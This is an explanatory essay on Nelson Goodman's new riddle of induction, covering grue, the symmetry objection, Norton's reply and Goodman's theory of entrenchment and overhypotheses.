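# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the projectibility of predicates

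## What Goodman's riddle says and how it changes Hume's problem

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which generalizations a body of evidence supports. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised it in a three-page note in 1946 and gave it its name and best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. For example, we infer that the next emerald will be green because every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman showed that the same emeralds fit equally well with a rival generalization, which uses the invented word "grue" and implies that emeralds first examined after a certain date will be blue. The riddle is to explain what is wrong with this rival, which nobody believes.

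Goodman put the question in terms of predicates, which are expressions such as "is green" or "conducts electricity" that are true of some things and false of others. To project a predicate is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. A predicate is projectible if its examined instances give reason to expect further instances. Goodman asked why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

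### Hume's problem and Goodman's dissolution of it

The older problem of induction comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, states it as a dilemma. Suppose someone asks for a good reason to expect the patterns in past observations to continue. The reason cannot be a priori (independent of experience), because the patterns are contingent, meaning that logic allows any of them to stop tomorrow. A reason from experience would be something like "expecting such patterns to continue has worked well so far". But relying on that record assumes that one more past pattern will continue, which is what the reason was supposed to justify. So there seems to be no good reason, and therefore no justification for a huge part of what people think they know. Hume thought people make predictions anyway because repeated experience forms habits.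 Someone who has often seen one kind of event followed by another comes to expect the second after seeing the first.

Many critics replied that Hume had explained where predictions come from but not what justifies them. Goodman thought Hume was closer to the truth than these critics, and he argued for this by analogy with deductive logic. On his view, a deductive argument is justified by conforming to the rules of logic, and the rules are justified only by conforming to the arguments people accept as valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes how a logician checks an argument that seems valid against the accepted rules. If the argument breaks a rule, the logician may reject the argument, or may amend the rule if the argument seems more certain than the rule. The rules must also be coherent, simple enough to use and applicable to any subject matter. The logician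 keeps adjusting the rules and the set of accepted arguments until the system is stable. In 1971 John Rawls named this "reflective equilibrium".

This reasoning is circular, since rules support inferences and inferences support rules. Goodman considered the circle harmless and held that nobody can demand or supply anything further. The same then applies to induction. If "justified" means guaranteed to come true, Hume's argument shows that nobody can justify predictions, and it was a mistake to ask. If it means conforming to rules that survive this mutual adjustment, the remaining task is to find those rules. Goodman could therefore call the old problem dissolved, because the demand for justification is replaced by the task of defining what separates the inductive inferences people accept on reflection from those they reject.

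Not everyone accepts that Hume's problem has been dissolved. Roberts still counts it as one of two big problems about induction, and he defends D. C. Williams's 1947 attempt to solve it outright. A sceptic can also fairly object that a well-ordered practice may still be unreliable. The new riddle arises whoever is right, because, as Roberts points out, past observations always exhibit indefinitely many patterns, which cannot all continue. Even someone with a full answer to Hume would have to choose among these patterns.

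### Instances, copper and third sons

By the 1940s several philosophers, Carl Hempel foremost among them, had begun trying to define confirmation. Hempel started from the idea that instances support a generalization, so that each black raven counts in favour of "all ravens are black". He tried to make this idea exact using only the logical form of sentences. Roughly, evidence about certain individuals confirms a generalization if it entails what the generalization would amount to if only those individuals existed. The report that *a* is an emerald and *a* is green entails that if *a* is an emerald, *a* is green, so it confirms "all emeralds are green". The definition was attractive because it would have made confirmation depend on form, whatever the subject, much as deductive validity does.

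Goodman first raises a difficulty for this idea using ordinary predicates. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. Observing that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons, even though the two inferences have the same form: this *F* is *G*, so (with some added confidence) all *F*s are *G*.

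Goodman called generalizations of the first kind lawlike, meaning that their instances can confirm them, whether or not they are true. The claim about the third sons is at best accidentally true. The two kinds also differ in what they imply about cases that never arise. If the thing in someone's hand were copper, it would conduct. But even if every man in the room is a third son, it does not follow that another man would have been one had he walked in. Hempel's definition therefore holds only for lawlike generalizations, so it needs a way to tell which generalizations are lawlike. Goodman's next example also casts doubt on the natural guess that the claim about the third sons fails to be lawlike because "in this room" restricts it to one place.

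### Grue, and the two predictions

The predicate "grue" depends on a time *t*, which is in the future but near enough that people will still be finding emeralds after it. A thing *x* is grue if and only if either someone examined *x* before *t* and *x* is green, or nobody examined *x* before *t* and *x* is blue. Green and blue things fall into four cases.

| Colour of the thing | Examined before *t*? | Is it green? | Is it grue? |
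|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green | No | Yes | No |
| Blue | Yes | No | No |
| Blue | No | No | Yes |

Goodman's companion word "bleen" applies to the green and blue things that are not grue. Things of any other colour are never grue. The second half of the definition of "grue" covers things that are never examined as well as things examined after *t*, so a blue sapphire that is never dug up is grue.

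Now suppose that before *t* a gemmologist has examined a great many emeralds and found every one green. The argument runs as follows.

1. Each of these emeralds is green, and each was among the things examined before *t*.
2. By the definition, anything examined before *t* is grue just in case it is green. So each of these emeralds is grue. For every entry "this emerald is green" in the gemmologist's notebook there is a parallel entry "this emerald is grue", and given the date of the examination the two are equivalent.
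3. The green entries are instances of "all emeralds are green", so on Hempel's idea they confirm it.
4. The grue entries are instances of "all emeralds are grue", so they confirm that too. There are just as many of them and no counterexamples, so the degree of confirmation is the same.
5. Take an emerald first examined after *t*. From "all emeralds are green" it follows that this emerald is green.
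6. From "all emeralds are grue" it follows that this emerald is grue. Nobody examined it before *t*, so by the definition it is blue.

Nothing is both green and blue all over, so the same evidence equally supports two predictions that cannot both come true. They conflict only if at least one emerald remains unexamined before *t*. Otherwise, the two generalizations would agree about every emerald.

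The philosopher Hooker points out that this result involves no logical contradiction, since one body of evidence can confirm two incompatible hypotheses without inconsistency. Even "the evidence confirms *H*" and "the evidence confirms not-*H*" contradict each other only if we add the principle that whatever confirms a hypothesis fails to confirm its denial. Hooker argues that the example shows, at most, that the definition of confirmation is inadequate. That is enough for Goodman, because he wanted a definition that matches the inferences people accept, and a definition on which the evidence supports blue emeralds as strongly as green ones does not.

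The problem gets worse because the subject of a generalization can be manipulated in the same way as its predicate. Goodman let "emerose" apply only to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been a green emerald, and therefore grue, so the evidence confirms "all emeroses are grue". A rose examined after *t* is an emerose, so if the generalization holds, it is grue and therefore blue. Observations of green emeralds thus confirm the prediction that roses examined after *t* will be blue.

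The same construction works for any kind of thing *K* and any property *P*. One predicate applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to *K*s examined later, and another applies to green things examined before *t* and to *P* things examined later. Everything examined so far that falls under the first also falls under the second, and the generalization that everything under the first falls under the second implies that *K*s examined later are *P*. *P* need not be a colour. Goodman's predicate "grund", for example, applies to things examined up to *t* that are green and to other things that are round, so observations of the colour of emeralds would support a prediction about the shape of the next one. A rule of induction that allows such predicates supports every prediction equally unless the prediction contradicts itself or what observers have already found, so the rule gives no reason to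 expect one outcome rather than another.

Roberts notes that emeralds are green by definition, because "emerald" means green beryl, so a blue stone would not count as one. Philosophers keep using emeralds out of tradition, but the argument works just as well with things whose colour is not part of their definition.

### The marbles of 1946

Goodman's first version of the riddle, in *A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946), used marbles and addressed the theories of confirmation that Hempel, Rudolf Carnap, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer had just published. Suppose someone drew one marble a day from a bowl for the ninety-nine days ending on VE Day (8 May 1945), and every marble was red. Anyone would expect the hundredth to be red. Let "S" apply to marbles drawn by VE Day that are red and to marbles drawn later that are not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S, so on these theories the evidence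 supports the prediction that the hundredth marble is S as strongly as the prediction that it is red. But the hundredth marble is drawn after VE Day, so if it is S, it is not red. Goodman judged that the evidence does not make the prediction that it is S any more credible.

The note also contains a version without dates. The marbles are labelled *a*1 to *a*100, with the numbers serving only to tell them apart, and "S" now means "is red and is not *a*100, or is not red and is *a*100". The first ninety-nine marbles are again S, and the hundredth is S only if it is not red. This matters for any answer that blames the problem on the reference to time, because the problem remains without it, although this version still mentions a particular marble.

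The theories under discussion required their basic predicates to be logically independent. "Red" and "S" are not, so no single system could contain both. Goodman considered this as a way out but thought it helped little, because a system with "S" alone is as admissible as one with "red" alone, and in that system the ninety-nine draws formally support the prediction that the next marble will not be red.

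A further example in the note, which Hempel constructed after a conversation with Goodman and W. V. Quine, involves no strange predicate like grue. An unfamiliar machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red and the rest are not. After ninety-six tosses, it seems an observer should be very confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. But the degree of confirmation that the Hempel–Oppenheim theory gives this prediction depends on how the same observations are described. If the evidence lists the tosses singly, two thirds of them are non-red and one third red, so the degree of confirmation is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, about 0.15. If the evidence treats each run of three tosses as one object, all thirty-two objects have the pattern "non-red, non-red, red", and the degree of confirmation is 1.

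Goodman argued that it would be fatal to answer that evidence should include everything observed, including the order of the tosses, which the first description left out. Suppose the ninety-six tosses had come out in a wholly irregular order. If we treat them all as one object with one long pattern, the hypothesis that the next ninety-six will repeat that pattern exactly gets a degree of confirmation of 1. And if the evidence had to include everything, it would include the date of each toss, and then no pattern could ever recur. The machine example makes the riddle look less like a puzzle about odd vocabulary, because the more contrived-looking description, in terms of triples, gives the sensible answer. A general ban on contrived predicates would therefore rule out good inductions along with bad ones. People plainly do select among patterns, and Goodman concluded that they do so by practical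 criteria that "seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

### No change of colour, and no doubt about green

On Goodman's definition, an emerald can be grue without changing colour, though readers often take "grue" to describe things that turn from green to blue at *t*. If all emeralds were grue, those examined before *t* would happen to be green and the rest blue, and each would keep its colour. In *Problems and Projects* (1972), Goodman called the colour-changing reading a common misunderstanding. He allowed that some writers, himself included on occasion, had applied "grue" to momentary stages of things, and he thought that basically the same riddle arises. But the difference affects some of the replies. For example, the fact that stones do not change colour overnight is no reason to dismiss the grue hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not require any of them to do so.

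Goodman agreed that the next emerald will be green, so it is also a mistake to read him as a sceptic about green emeralds. In his 1946 note he found it clear which of the two predicates people project, and he did not suggest that they should do otherwise. He was more explicit in a July 1947 letter to Quine and Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He admitted that he could not define projectibility, but said that he could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible. He was like someone who can sort valid arguments from invalid ones but has not yet written down the rules. Insisting that the next emerald will be green therefore does not answer the riddle, because Goodman wanted to know what that prediction rests on.

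### Which regularities form habits?

Goodman accepted Hume's view that predictions come from habits, and habits from regularities in experience, but objected that Hume never said which regularities produce habits. Every emerald anyone has observed has been both green and grue, yet people have formed the habit of expecting green and not grue. Some regularity in past cases fits almost any prediction, so saying that sound predictions follow past regularities rules out almost nothing.

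Philosophers already knew by 1946 that the past does not settle the future. Goodman added that a rule of the form "when all examined *F*s have been *G*, expect all *F*s to be *G*" cannot be right for every *F* and *G*, and that the rule's form does not show where it holds. He proposed looking at which predicates people have actually projected in the past, and he called a predicate's record of such use its entrenchment. Others have appealed to facts about the world, to how observers gather their samples, or to the probabilities people assign before seeing the evidence.

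These proposals have different aims. Goodman asked for a definition that draws the line where careful reasoners already draw it. Roberts also asks for an epistemically justified way of choosing which patterns to expect to continue, so an account can meet Goodman's standard and fail Roberts's. Either way, the account must distinguish "green" from "grue" without assuming which of them is projectible, and it must work for the undated marbles and the machine as well as the emeralds. What does the green generalization have that the grue one lacks, and is it a reason to expect green emeralds after *t*, or only a description of what people expect anyway?

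## The view that grue is a defective predicate, and the symmetry reply

Perhaps "grue" is simply a defective predicate, and "green" needs no special merit. The definition of "grue" mentions a date and joins two colours with an "or", so grue things need not look alike. If such faults disqualify a predicate, Hempel's idea that instances confirm a generalization needs only a small change, which is to require that the generalization's predicates not be defective.

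Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, defended this view in reply to the marble example in *A Query on Confirmation*. He sorted properties by what is needed to express them. A purely qualitative property, such as being red, can be expressed without naming any particular thing, place or time. A purely positional property, such as being either the seventh marble or the twelfth, can be expressed using only such names and logical terms. A mixed property requires both names and qualitative terms. Carnap held that purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not. Goodman's predicate "S" is mixed even in its undated version, which names a marble, so Carnap's test identifies a case that a ban on dates alone would miss.

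The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *Note on Russell's anticipations*, credits Bertrand Russell with independently finding essentially the same problem as Goodman in *Human Knowledge* (1948), and with solving it. Russell's remedy was to exclude "manufactured" classes, which are defined partly by listing their members.

We have good reason to distrust such predicates. Examining emeralds has so far tested only the half of the definition of "grue" that concerns green things. The evidence seems to extend to the half about blue things only because one word covers both. Some ordinary words raise the same worry. "Jade", for example, applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a laboratory that had tested only jadeite would be rash to state the density of jade.

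Salmon based a further test on how people learn words. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) he defended a rule that projects observed frequencies onto the long run, and argued that it leads to no contradiction if we restrict the predicates it may use. He favoured predicates that a teacher can define ostensively, by pointing to samples that visibly resemble one another. A child can learn "green" from a leaf, a bottle and an emerald, but grue things from both sides of *t* share no look that a teacher could point to.

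### Defining green from grue

Goodman replied that all of this depends on which words we start from. The first two definitions below explain "grue" and "bleen" to an English speaker, and the last two explain "green" and "blue" to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

- "Grue" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are green, and to all other things just in case they are blue.
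- "Bleen" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are blue, and to all other things just in case they are green.
- "Green" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are grue, and to all other things just in case they are bleen.
- "Blue" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are bleen, and to all other things just in case they are grue.

The definition of "green" follows from those of "grue" and "bleen". Among things examined before *t*, the green ones are exactly the grue ones, and among all other things, they are exactly the bleen ones.

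In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2004) points out that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout turns the first pair of definitions into the second. This symmetry lets a grue-speaker make every complaint about the form of the definition of "grue" against "green" instead. To him, "green" mentions a date and joins two unlike properties with an "or". He can also object that the evidence has tested only half of the green hypothesis, since every examined emerald was grue and nobody has tested whether the rest are bleen. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, observes that nobody in the debate disputes these definitions, although some philosophers doubt that anyone could have "grue" and "bleen" in their mother tongue.

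Carnap could still insist that green is qualitative in itself, whatever language people speak. Goodman objected in "On Infirmities of Confirmation-Theory", which appeared in the same journal issue as Carnap's paper. He compared asking whether a property can be broken down into simpler ones to asking whether a body is moving. Neither question has an answer until we specify a frame of reference. Carnap ended the exchange with a short reply in 1948. Goodman's point also threatens the suggestion that the green hypothesis is simpler, since simplicity may depend on the starting vocabulary too.

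### Banning hypotheses that name a place or time

A rule of induction that restricts whole hypotheses instead of single predicates cannot just ban sentences that contain a date, because "all emeralds are grue" contains none. It would have to ban every hypothesis equivalent to one that names a place or time. But every hypothesis has such an equivalent. For example, "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". The extended ban would therefore leave nothing to project.

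A weaker ban would exclude a hypothesis only if all its equivalents name a place or time. This would exclude nothing, because anyone can remove the name by coining a word, as Goodman coined "grue". Speaks (2006) makes a similar point about predicates in the teaching notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. The word "grue" does not mention a time, and every predicate, including "green", can be broken down into terms that do.

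So the ban works only if we already know which predicates are really positional, and that is what Carnap and Goodman disagreed about. Even if Carnap was right that we do know, the ban would still exclude some good inductions. In 1982 the United States Mint changed its one-cent coin from mostly copper to mostly zinc. Someone who tests a few hundred American cents minted since 1983, and finds them all mostly zinc, has good reason to expect the same of the next one. The ban would exclude this induction because the generalization names a country and a date.

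The ban would also permit some bad inductions. Suppose the heaviest emerald examined so far weighs two kilograms. We can define a predicate that applies to things of up to two kilograms if and only if they are green, and to heavier things if and only if they are blue. This predicate mentions no date or individual, and anyone can apply it by looking at a thing and weighing it. Every examined emerald satisfies it, and if all emeralds do, then those over two kilograms are blue. Features other than weight would also work, since any finite sample leaves part of some range uncovered. We also can't exclude every predicate that switches at a threshold. At ordinary pressure, water is liquid at 90 °C and steam at 110 °C, and a good generalization about water has to allow for that.

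### Must a grue-speaker know the date?

The definitions are symmetrical, but Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein argued in "On the New Riddle of Induction" (1960) that the two speakers might still differ in how they apply their words. They imagined a speaker called Mr. Grue and thought he would need something like extrasensory perception to recognize a thing as grue.

A blog post, *Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008), gives a concrete version of the argument. Suppose *t* has passed and emeralds are still green. Someone hands a grue-speaker an emerald and lets him inspect it in good light for as long as he likes. He cannot tell whether it is grue or bleen until he learns when it was first observed, whereas an English speaker sees immediately that it is green.

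A commenter objected that this begs the question. If "grue" is a basic word for the grue-speaker, he can see that the stone is grue, and it is the English speaker who needs to know the date. The post's author had a good answer. Suppose both speakers could apply their words at sight and were looking at the same stone. If one sees that it is green and the other sees that it is grue, somebody must have examined it before *t*. If the second sees that it is bleen, nobody did. Together they could tell whether anyone had examined the stone before *t* just by looking at it, which is impossible. So speakers can apply at most one of the two vocabularies at sight.

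For the symmetry to hold, the grue-speaker would have to find that green things examined before *t* and blue things first examined afterwards look alike. Warren quotes the philosopher Christopher Dorst, who accepts this and concludes that a grue-speaker would have the opposite conception of similarity from ours. Warren replies that someone who used "similar" so differently would not mean what we mean by it, so the two sides would not be disagreeing. In any case, the asymmetry is real for people with eyes like ours, because human eyes respond to light, and light carries no information about when someone first examined a stone.

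*Prediction and predication* (1993) argues that Goodman's definition of "green" with a reference to time does not show that being positional is only relative to a language. To show that, he would have had to define "grue" without a reference to time. The paper argues that this is impossible because a single sample is enough to define "green" ostensively, by pointing, but no sample can define "grue" this way.

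What the grue-speaker needs to know depends on the definition of "grue". Barker and Achinstein, and Goodman in his reply to them, applied the term to momentary stages of things, so their Mr. Grue needs to know the date. On the original definition, he needs to know when someone first examined the object. Before *t* the difference hardly matters, because anything he looks at is examined before *t*. As long as he knows that *t* has not arrived, he can call every green thing grue at a glance.

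This asymmetry does not explain why "green" is projectible. It takes an instrument to tell that a piece of copper conducts electricity, yet "conducts electricity" is one of Goodman's own examples of a projectible predicate. A defender of the pointing test could apply it only to basic predicates and build "conducts electricity" out of observable ones, such as the position of a needle on a dial. But "grue" can also be built out of observable predicates, from "green", "blue" and the reading of a clock, so the defender would then need a rule about which constructions preserve projectibility. Finding that rule is the original problem. Nor is a predicate defective just because applying it takes more than a look. Nobody considers "knowledge" a defective word, even though, as another commenter on the 2008 post pointed out, no examination of a person's mind shows whether he *knows* something, because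 knowledge also requires that what he believes is true.

Teaching by pointing also relies on induction. Any green sample that a teacher points to before *t* is also grue, so children who learn "green" from such samples have extended the word to new things in one way rather than another. Their learning the word confirms that people project green, which Goodman never doubted, but it does not settle whether they have a reason to.

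Still, Barker and Achinstein were partly right. Whether a stone is green depends only on the stone, but whether it is grue also depends on whether and when people have examined it. This difference would be a reason to expect green emeralds if we could add that the colours of gems do not depend on when people examine them. Almost everyone believes that, but it is a belief about the world and does not follow from the definitions of "green" and "grue".

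### Norton's argument from complete symmetry

Norton thinks beliefs of this kind are all we need, and that the symmetry of the definitions was never a threat to them. He thinks the riddle's novelty is its general argument that no theory of induction can ever favour green over grue, because every ground that favours green has a matching ground that favours grue. The point that a pattern can continue in many ways was older, and the economist and logician W. S. Jevons had illustrated it with number patterns in 1874. Norton replies that the symmetry either extends to all the relevant facts or does not, and that the general argument fails in either case.

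Suppose first that the symmetry extends to all predicates. Norton calls two descriptions symmetrical if they consist of the same sentences and formulas with only the labels exchanged. If two such descriptions concern different facts, the difference must lie in something that neither of them states. So if they cover all of science, the difference lies outside science, and if they cover everything that can be expressed, the difference is inexpressible. Norton allows that such a difference might exist, but he sees little reason to believe that it does. The natural conclusion is that the two descriptions are the same account in different notation, so a theory of induction *should* treat them alike.

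He illustrates this with an old thought experiment in which everything doubles in size overnight. Suppose all durations also double and all masses halve. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its value stays the same. Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, has the units of mass times length squared divided by time, so its value is also unchanged (½ × 4 ÷ 2 = 1). The frequency of green light drops from 550 to 275 terahertz, which is infrared, but every clock and instrument has changed to match. Leaving aside gravity, which would reveal the change, no measurement could show that anything had happened. Norton concludes that "everything doubled" merely redescribes an unchanged world in smaller units. He then defines a relative of grue, "green#", which applies to emeralds that are green before the doubling and infrared after it. Past observations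 confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green#" equally, which is harmless because the two sentences describe the same facts.

A second example is closer to Goodman's. Each emerald is either a sphere or a carved hand, and each exists in its own space, with no route from one space to another. Nobody could carry a glove between two emeralds to check whether they have the same handedness, and Norton stipulates that no law of nature settles this either. Observers in each space send reports of what they find, and every report before *t* is of a right hand. "Reft-handed" applies to emeralds that are reported before *t* and right-handed, and to emeralds that are not reported before *t* and left-handed. In this world "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" have the same factual content, which is that no emerald is a sphere.

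If the symmetry does not extend to all the facts, as Norton thinks is actually the case, a theory of induction can use the facts that break it. For emeralds, the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share physical properties, including colour, but not grue-like properties. So finding that some emeralds are green supports the claim that all are green, but the same does not hold for grue. Norton develops this elsewhere into a "material" theory, on which local facts, rather than universal rules, license inductive inferences.

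### What Norton's argument leaves unsolved

The case of complete symmetry does not fit Goodman's emeralds. Norton admits that he found no simple way to extend the exchange of green and grue to the whole of science, so he used the overnight doubling instead. The doubling changes everything alike, whereas "grue" separates things by when people examined them. If all emeralds are grue, anyone can put an emerald dug up after *t* beside a museum emerald examined before *t* and see that they differ. Norton had to place every emerald in his world of carved hands in a separate space to rule out such comparisons. Goodman's two hypotheses differ on something visible and easy to express, so they are not two notations for one fact.

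The remaining problem is how anyone knows, before *t*, the facts that break the symmetry. "Gems of one type share their colour" is a generalization from examined gems, and those same gems fit the rival generalization that gems of one type share their grue-like properties. Every emerald examined so far has been grue, and every piece of lapis lazuli, which is blue, has been bleen. Norton expects the question and says that answering it leads to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. But each of those also has a rival that fits the observations made so far. A rival theory only has to fit every observation made before *t* and disagree with accepted science about some made later, so it does not need to mirror accepted science in every respect.

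Goodman (1984) held that a valid induction requires "right categorization" as well as certain formal relations between its sentences, and that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false. If so, we cannot determine which categories to use just by adding more true sentences to the premises. Norton could correctly answer that whether two stones match is a fact in any vocabulary, but for stones that nobody has examined yet, that fact is what we are trying to predict.

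Norton would say that this is only the old problem of choosing between continuations of a pattern. He shows that defining "green" in terms of "grue" cannot prove that every theory of induction must fail, but Goodman did not think it could. Goodman looked for a solution outside the definitions, in the record of past projections, where "green" and "grue" are not symmetrical.

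## Goodman's own answer, entrenchment by past use

By the time Goodman invented "grue", people had projected "green" many times but had never projected "grue". In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he based his answer to the riddle on that difference. His procedure starts with all the hypotheses that fit the evidence and eliminates those whose predicates have the weaker record of past projections.

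### Projections and the record they leave

The theory deals with generalizations of the form "all *F*s are *G*s", and the first step uses only the evidence available at a given time. A hypothesis is supported if observers have found at least one *F* that is *G*. It is violated if they have found an *F* that is not *G*, and exhausted if they have checked every *F*. Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted go on to the next step. Before *t*, both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" meet all three conditions.

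To project a hypothesis, in Goodman's sense, is to adopt it while it is in this condition. The hypothesis need not be true or even sensible. Europeans projected "all swans are white" for centuries before they saw the black swans of Australia, and those projections still count in the records of "swan" and "white". A predicate's entrenchment is the standing it gains from its record of past projections.

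Strictly speaking, entrenchment belongs to the class of things that a predicate selects, as Dorst (2014) stresses in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. A German who projects "grün" therefore adds to the entrenchment of "green", and a newly coined synonym for "green" is as entrenched as "green" from the start. So is an odd predicate that happens to apply to exactly the green things. This does no harm, because a generalization that used the odd predicate would be true if and only if the one with "green" was.

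### How one hypothesis overrides another

Two hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible claims about at least one unexamined thing. One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if its predicate in one position (subject or predicate) is much better entrenched and its predicate in the other position is at least as well entrenched. It overrides its rival unless it conflicts with a hypothesis that is even better entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the three verdicts that Goodman built on this relation.

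- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and something overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it.
- A hypothesis is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or if another hypothesis overrides it.
- A hypothesis is *nonprojectible* if it and a rival are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, they conflict, and nothing overrides either of them.

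"All emeralds are grue" conflicts with "all emeralds are green" over every emerald first examined after *t*. The two have the same subject, and "green" is far better entrenched than "grue". The green hypothesis conflicts with nothing better entrenched than itself, so it overrides the grue hypothesis, which is therefore unprojectible. Other rivals that predict a new colour after *t* are overridden in the same way, so the green hypothesis is projectible.

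A hypothesis can also fail because of its subject. Let "emeruby" apply to emeralds examined before *t* and to rubies not examined before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far is a green emerald, which supports "all emerubies are green". Its predicate is well entrenched, and it does not conflict with "all emeralds are green". But it implies that rubies not examined before *t* are green, so it conflicts with "all rubies are red". "Red" is about as well entrenched as "green", and "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby", so the hypothesis about rubies overrides it.

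Entrenchment cannot eliminate "all emeralds are grund" so directly. This hypothesis implies that the remaining emeralds are round, and an emerald can be both green and round, so "all emeralds are green" does not conflict with it and cannot override it. But it does conflict with other hypotheses. Let "grare" apply to green things examined before *t* and to square things otherwise. The same emeralds support "all emeralds are grare", which implies that the remaining emeralds are square and therefore not round. Nobody has projected either predicate, so neither hypothesis overrides the other, and both receive Goodman's third verdict, nonprojectible. Any hypothesis that predicts shape from observations of colour will conflict with a similar one whose predicate is equally poorly entrenched.

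The rule took this form in 1970, when Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler and Goodman published "An Improvement in the Theory of Projectibility", which replaced the elimination rules of Goodman's 1955 book with the single test of overriding.

### New words and inherited entrenchment

Goodman took care that his rule, which favors predicates with a record of past use, did not ban new vocabulary. A predicate's novelty counts against it only when a hypothesis containing it conflicts with a better entrenched hypothesis. "Radioactive" was once as new as "grue", but the first generalizations about radioactive substances mostly concerned effects that nobody had held a view on, so few of them conflicted with entrenched hypotheses.

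New words can also inherit entrenchment. Goodman called one predicate a parent of another if the first applies to the class of things that the second picks out. For example, "chemical element" is a parent of "gallium" because it applies to the class of gallium samples. When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875, nobody had projected the word, but chemists had long projected hypotheses about elements. The word "galliron", coined for gallium examined before *t* and iron examined later, would have an equally short record but no well-entrenched parent. Goodman let inherited entrenchment decide between predicates when their own records are about equal.

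Goodman's rule therefore treats new predicates fairly when they open up a new subject or compete with other new predicates, but it puts them at a disadvantage against established hypotheses. In 1913 chemists had good reason to think that all lead had the same atomic weight, since every careful measurement had agreed. Frederick Soddy, who introduced the word "isotope" that year, expected lead from thorium ores to be heavier, and measurements in 1914 showed that he was right. Before those measurements, Goodman's rule favoured the old hypothesis, whose predicates chemists had projected for a century. Soddy's hypothesis had no examined instances, so it failed the first step. A defender can reply that Soddy relied on a theory of radioactive decay and not on instances of his generalization, and that Goodman was only trying to say when instances confirm a hypothesis. That is true, but it means that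 entrenchment covers only part of the reasoning by which scientists choose between hypotheses. Within that part, the rule always favours the hypothesis with the older vocabulary until an observation contradicts that hypothesis.

### Overhypotheses and the bags of marbles

The three verdicts are coarse, since projectible hypotheses can deserve very different degrees of confidence. Goodman refined them with what he called overhypotheses. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour, red in one bag, blue in another and so on. She then draws one red marble from a fresh bag, bag B. She can be fairly confident that all the marbles in B are red, and much more confident than if the earlier bags had held a mixture.

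The marbles from the earlier bags support a more general hypothesis, "every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour". None of them is an instance of "all the marbles in bag B are red", and many were not red. Goodman counted the general hypothesis as an overhypothesis of the one about bag B because each of its predicates is a parent of the corresponding predicate in that one. "Bagful in this stack" applies to the class of marbles in B, and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things.

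How much an overhypothesis adds depends on how much evidence supports it, how specific it is, and whether it is itself projectible. Twenty uniform bags give it more support than two. If bags around the world are mostly uniform but the bags in this stack have turned out mixed, the stack is the better guide to bag B because it is more specific. Goodman illustrated the need for projectibility with the invented word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to the contents of bag B. Even if each naval fleet were uniform in colour, "every bagleet is uniform in colour" would give us almost no reason to expect the marbles to match, because "bagleet" has no record of projection.

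Overhypotheses also explain why "All the men in this room are third sons" gains no support from its instances, even though it contains no invented predicate and no obvious rival overrides it. Its overhypothesis would be that the men in any one room all have the same birth order, which is plainly false. By contrast, "All copper conducts electricity" has a good overhypothesis, that samples of the same metal behave alike in an electric circuit.

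Norton's fact about gems, that those of one type share their colour, works in the same way. Goodman could also prefer it to its grue-like rival, because people have projected colours across types of gem but never grue-like properties. The choice still depends on past use, so overhypotheses extend entrenchment without replacing it. Cognitive scientists later modelled overhypotheses probabilistically and looked for evidence of them in infants.

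### The charge of luck

On Goodman's view, people's judgment that "green" is projectible grew out of their habit of projecting it, rather than the other way round. He therefore denied that it was luck that the predicates people happened to project are the ones that deserve projection. As he put it, "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones".

This answer works well if "the right predicates" means those that careful reasoners accept. That they match the record of use is then no more surprising than that native speakers' grammar matches the way they talk. The charge still applies if "the right predicates" means those whose predictions come true. If a people had projected "grue" for a thousand years, then by Goodman's rule they should expect the first emerald examined after *t* to be blue, while English speakers should expect it to be green. At most one group will be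 right, and the rule gives neither group any reason to think that it will be the one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes projectibility, on this account, as essentially a matter of which language people use and have used.

Goodman was willing to accept that. In *Problems and Projects* he traced the use of some predicates and not others to "chance choices sanctified by habit". He also rejected the suggestion that people had evolved by natural selection to pick out the useful classes. Until *t*, creatures that expected green and creatures that expected grue would have made the same predictions about emeralds with the same success, so selection could not have favored one over the other.

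That argument is weaker than it looks, since "grue" has many relatives with earlier dates. Someone who had projected the version of "grue" that switches in 1900 would have expected blue emeralds in 1901 and been wrong. Predicates that switch at a date would therefore have a long record of failure if anybody had used them, which is a reason to think that the success of "green" was no accident. But extending this pattern to a switch whose date has not yet passed is another projection, and a defender of "grue" can describe the record differently, by saying that switching predicates fail when their dates fall before *t*. Goodman could reply that this description is badly entrenched, but not that the failures alone rule it out.

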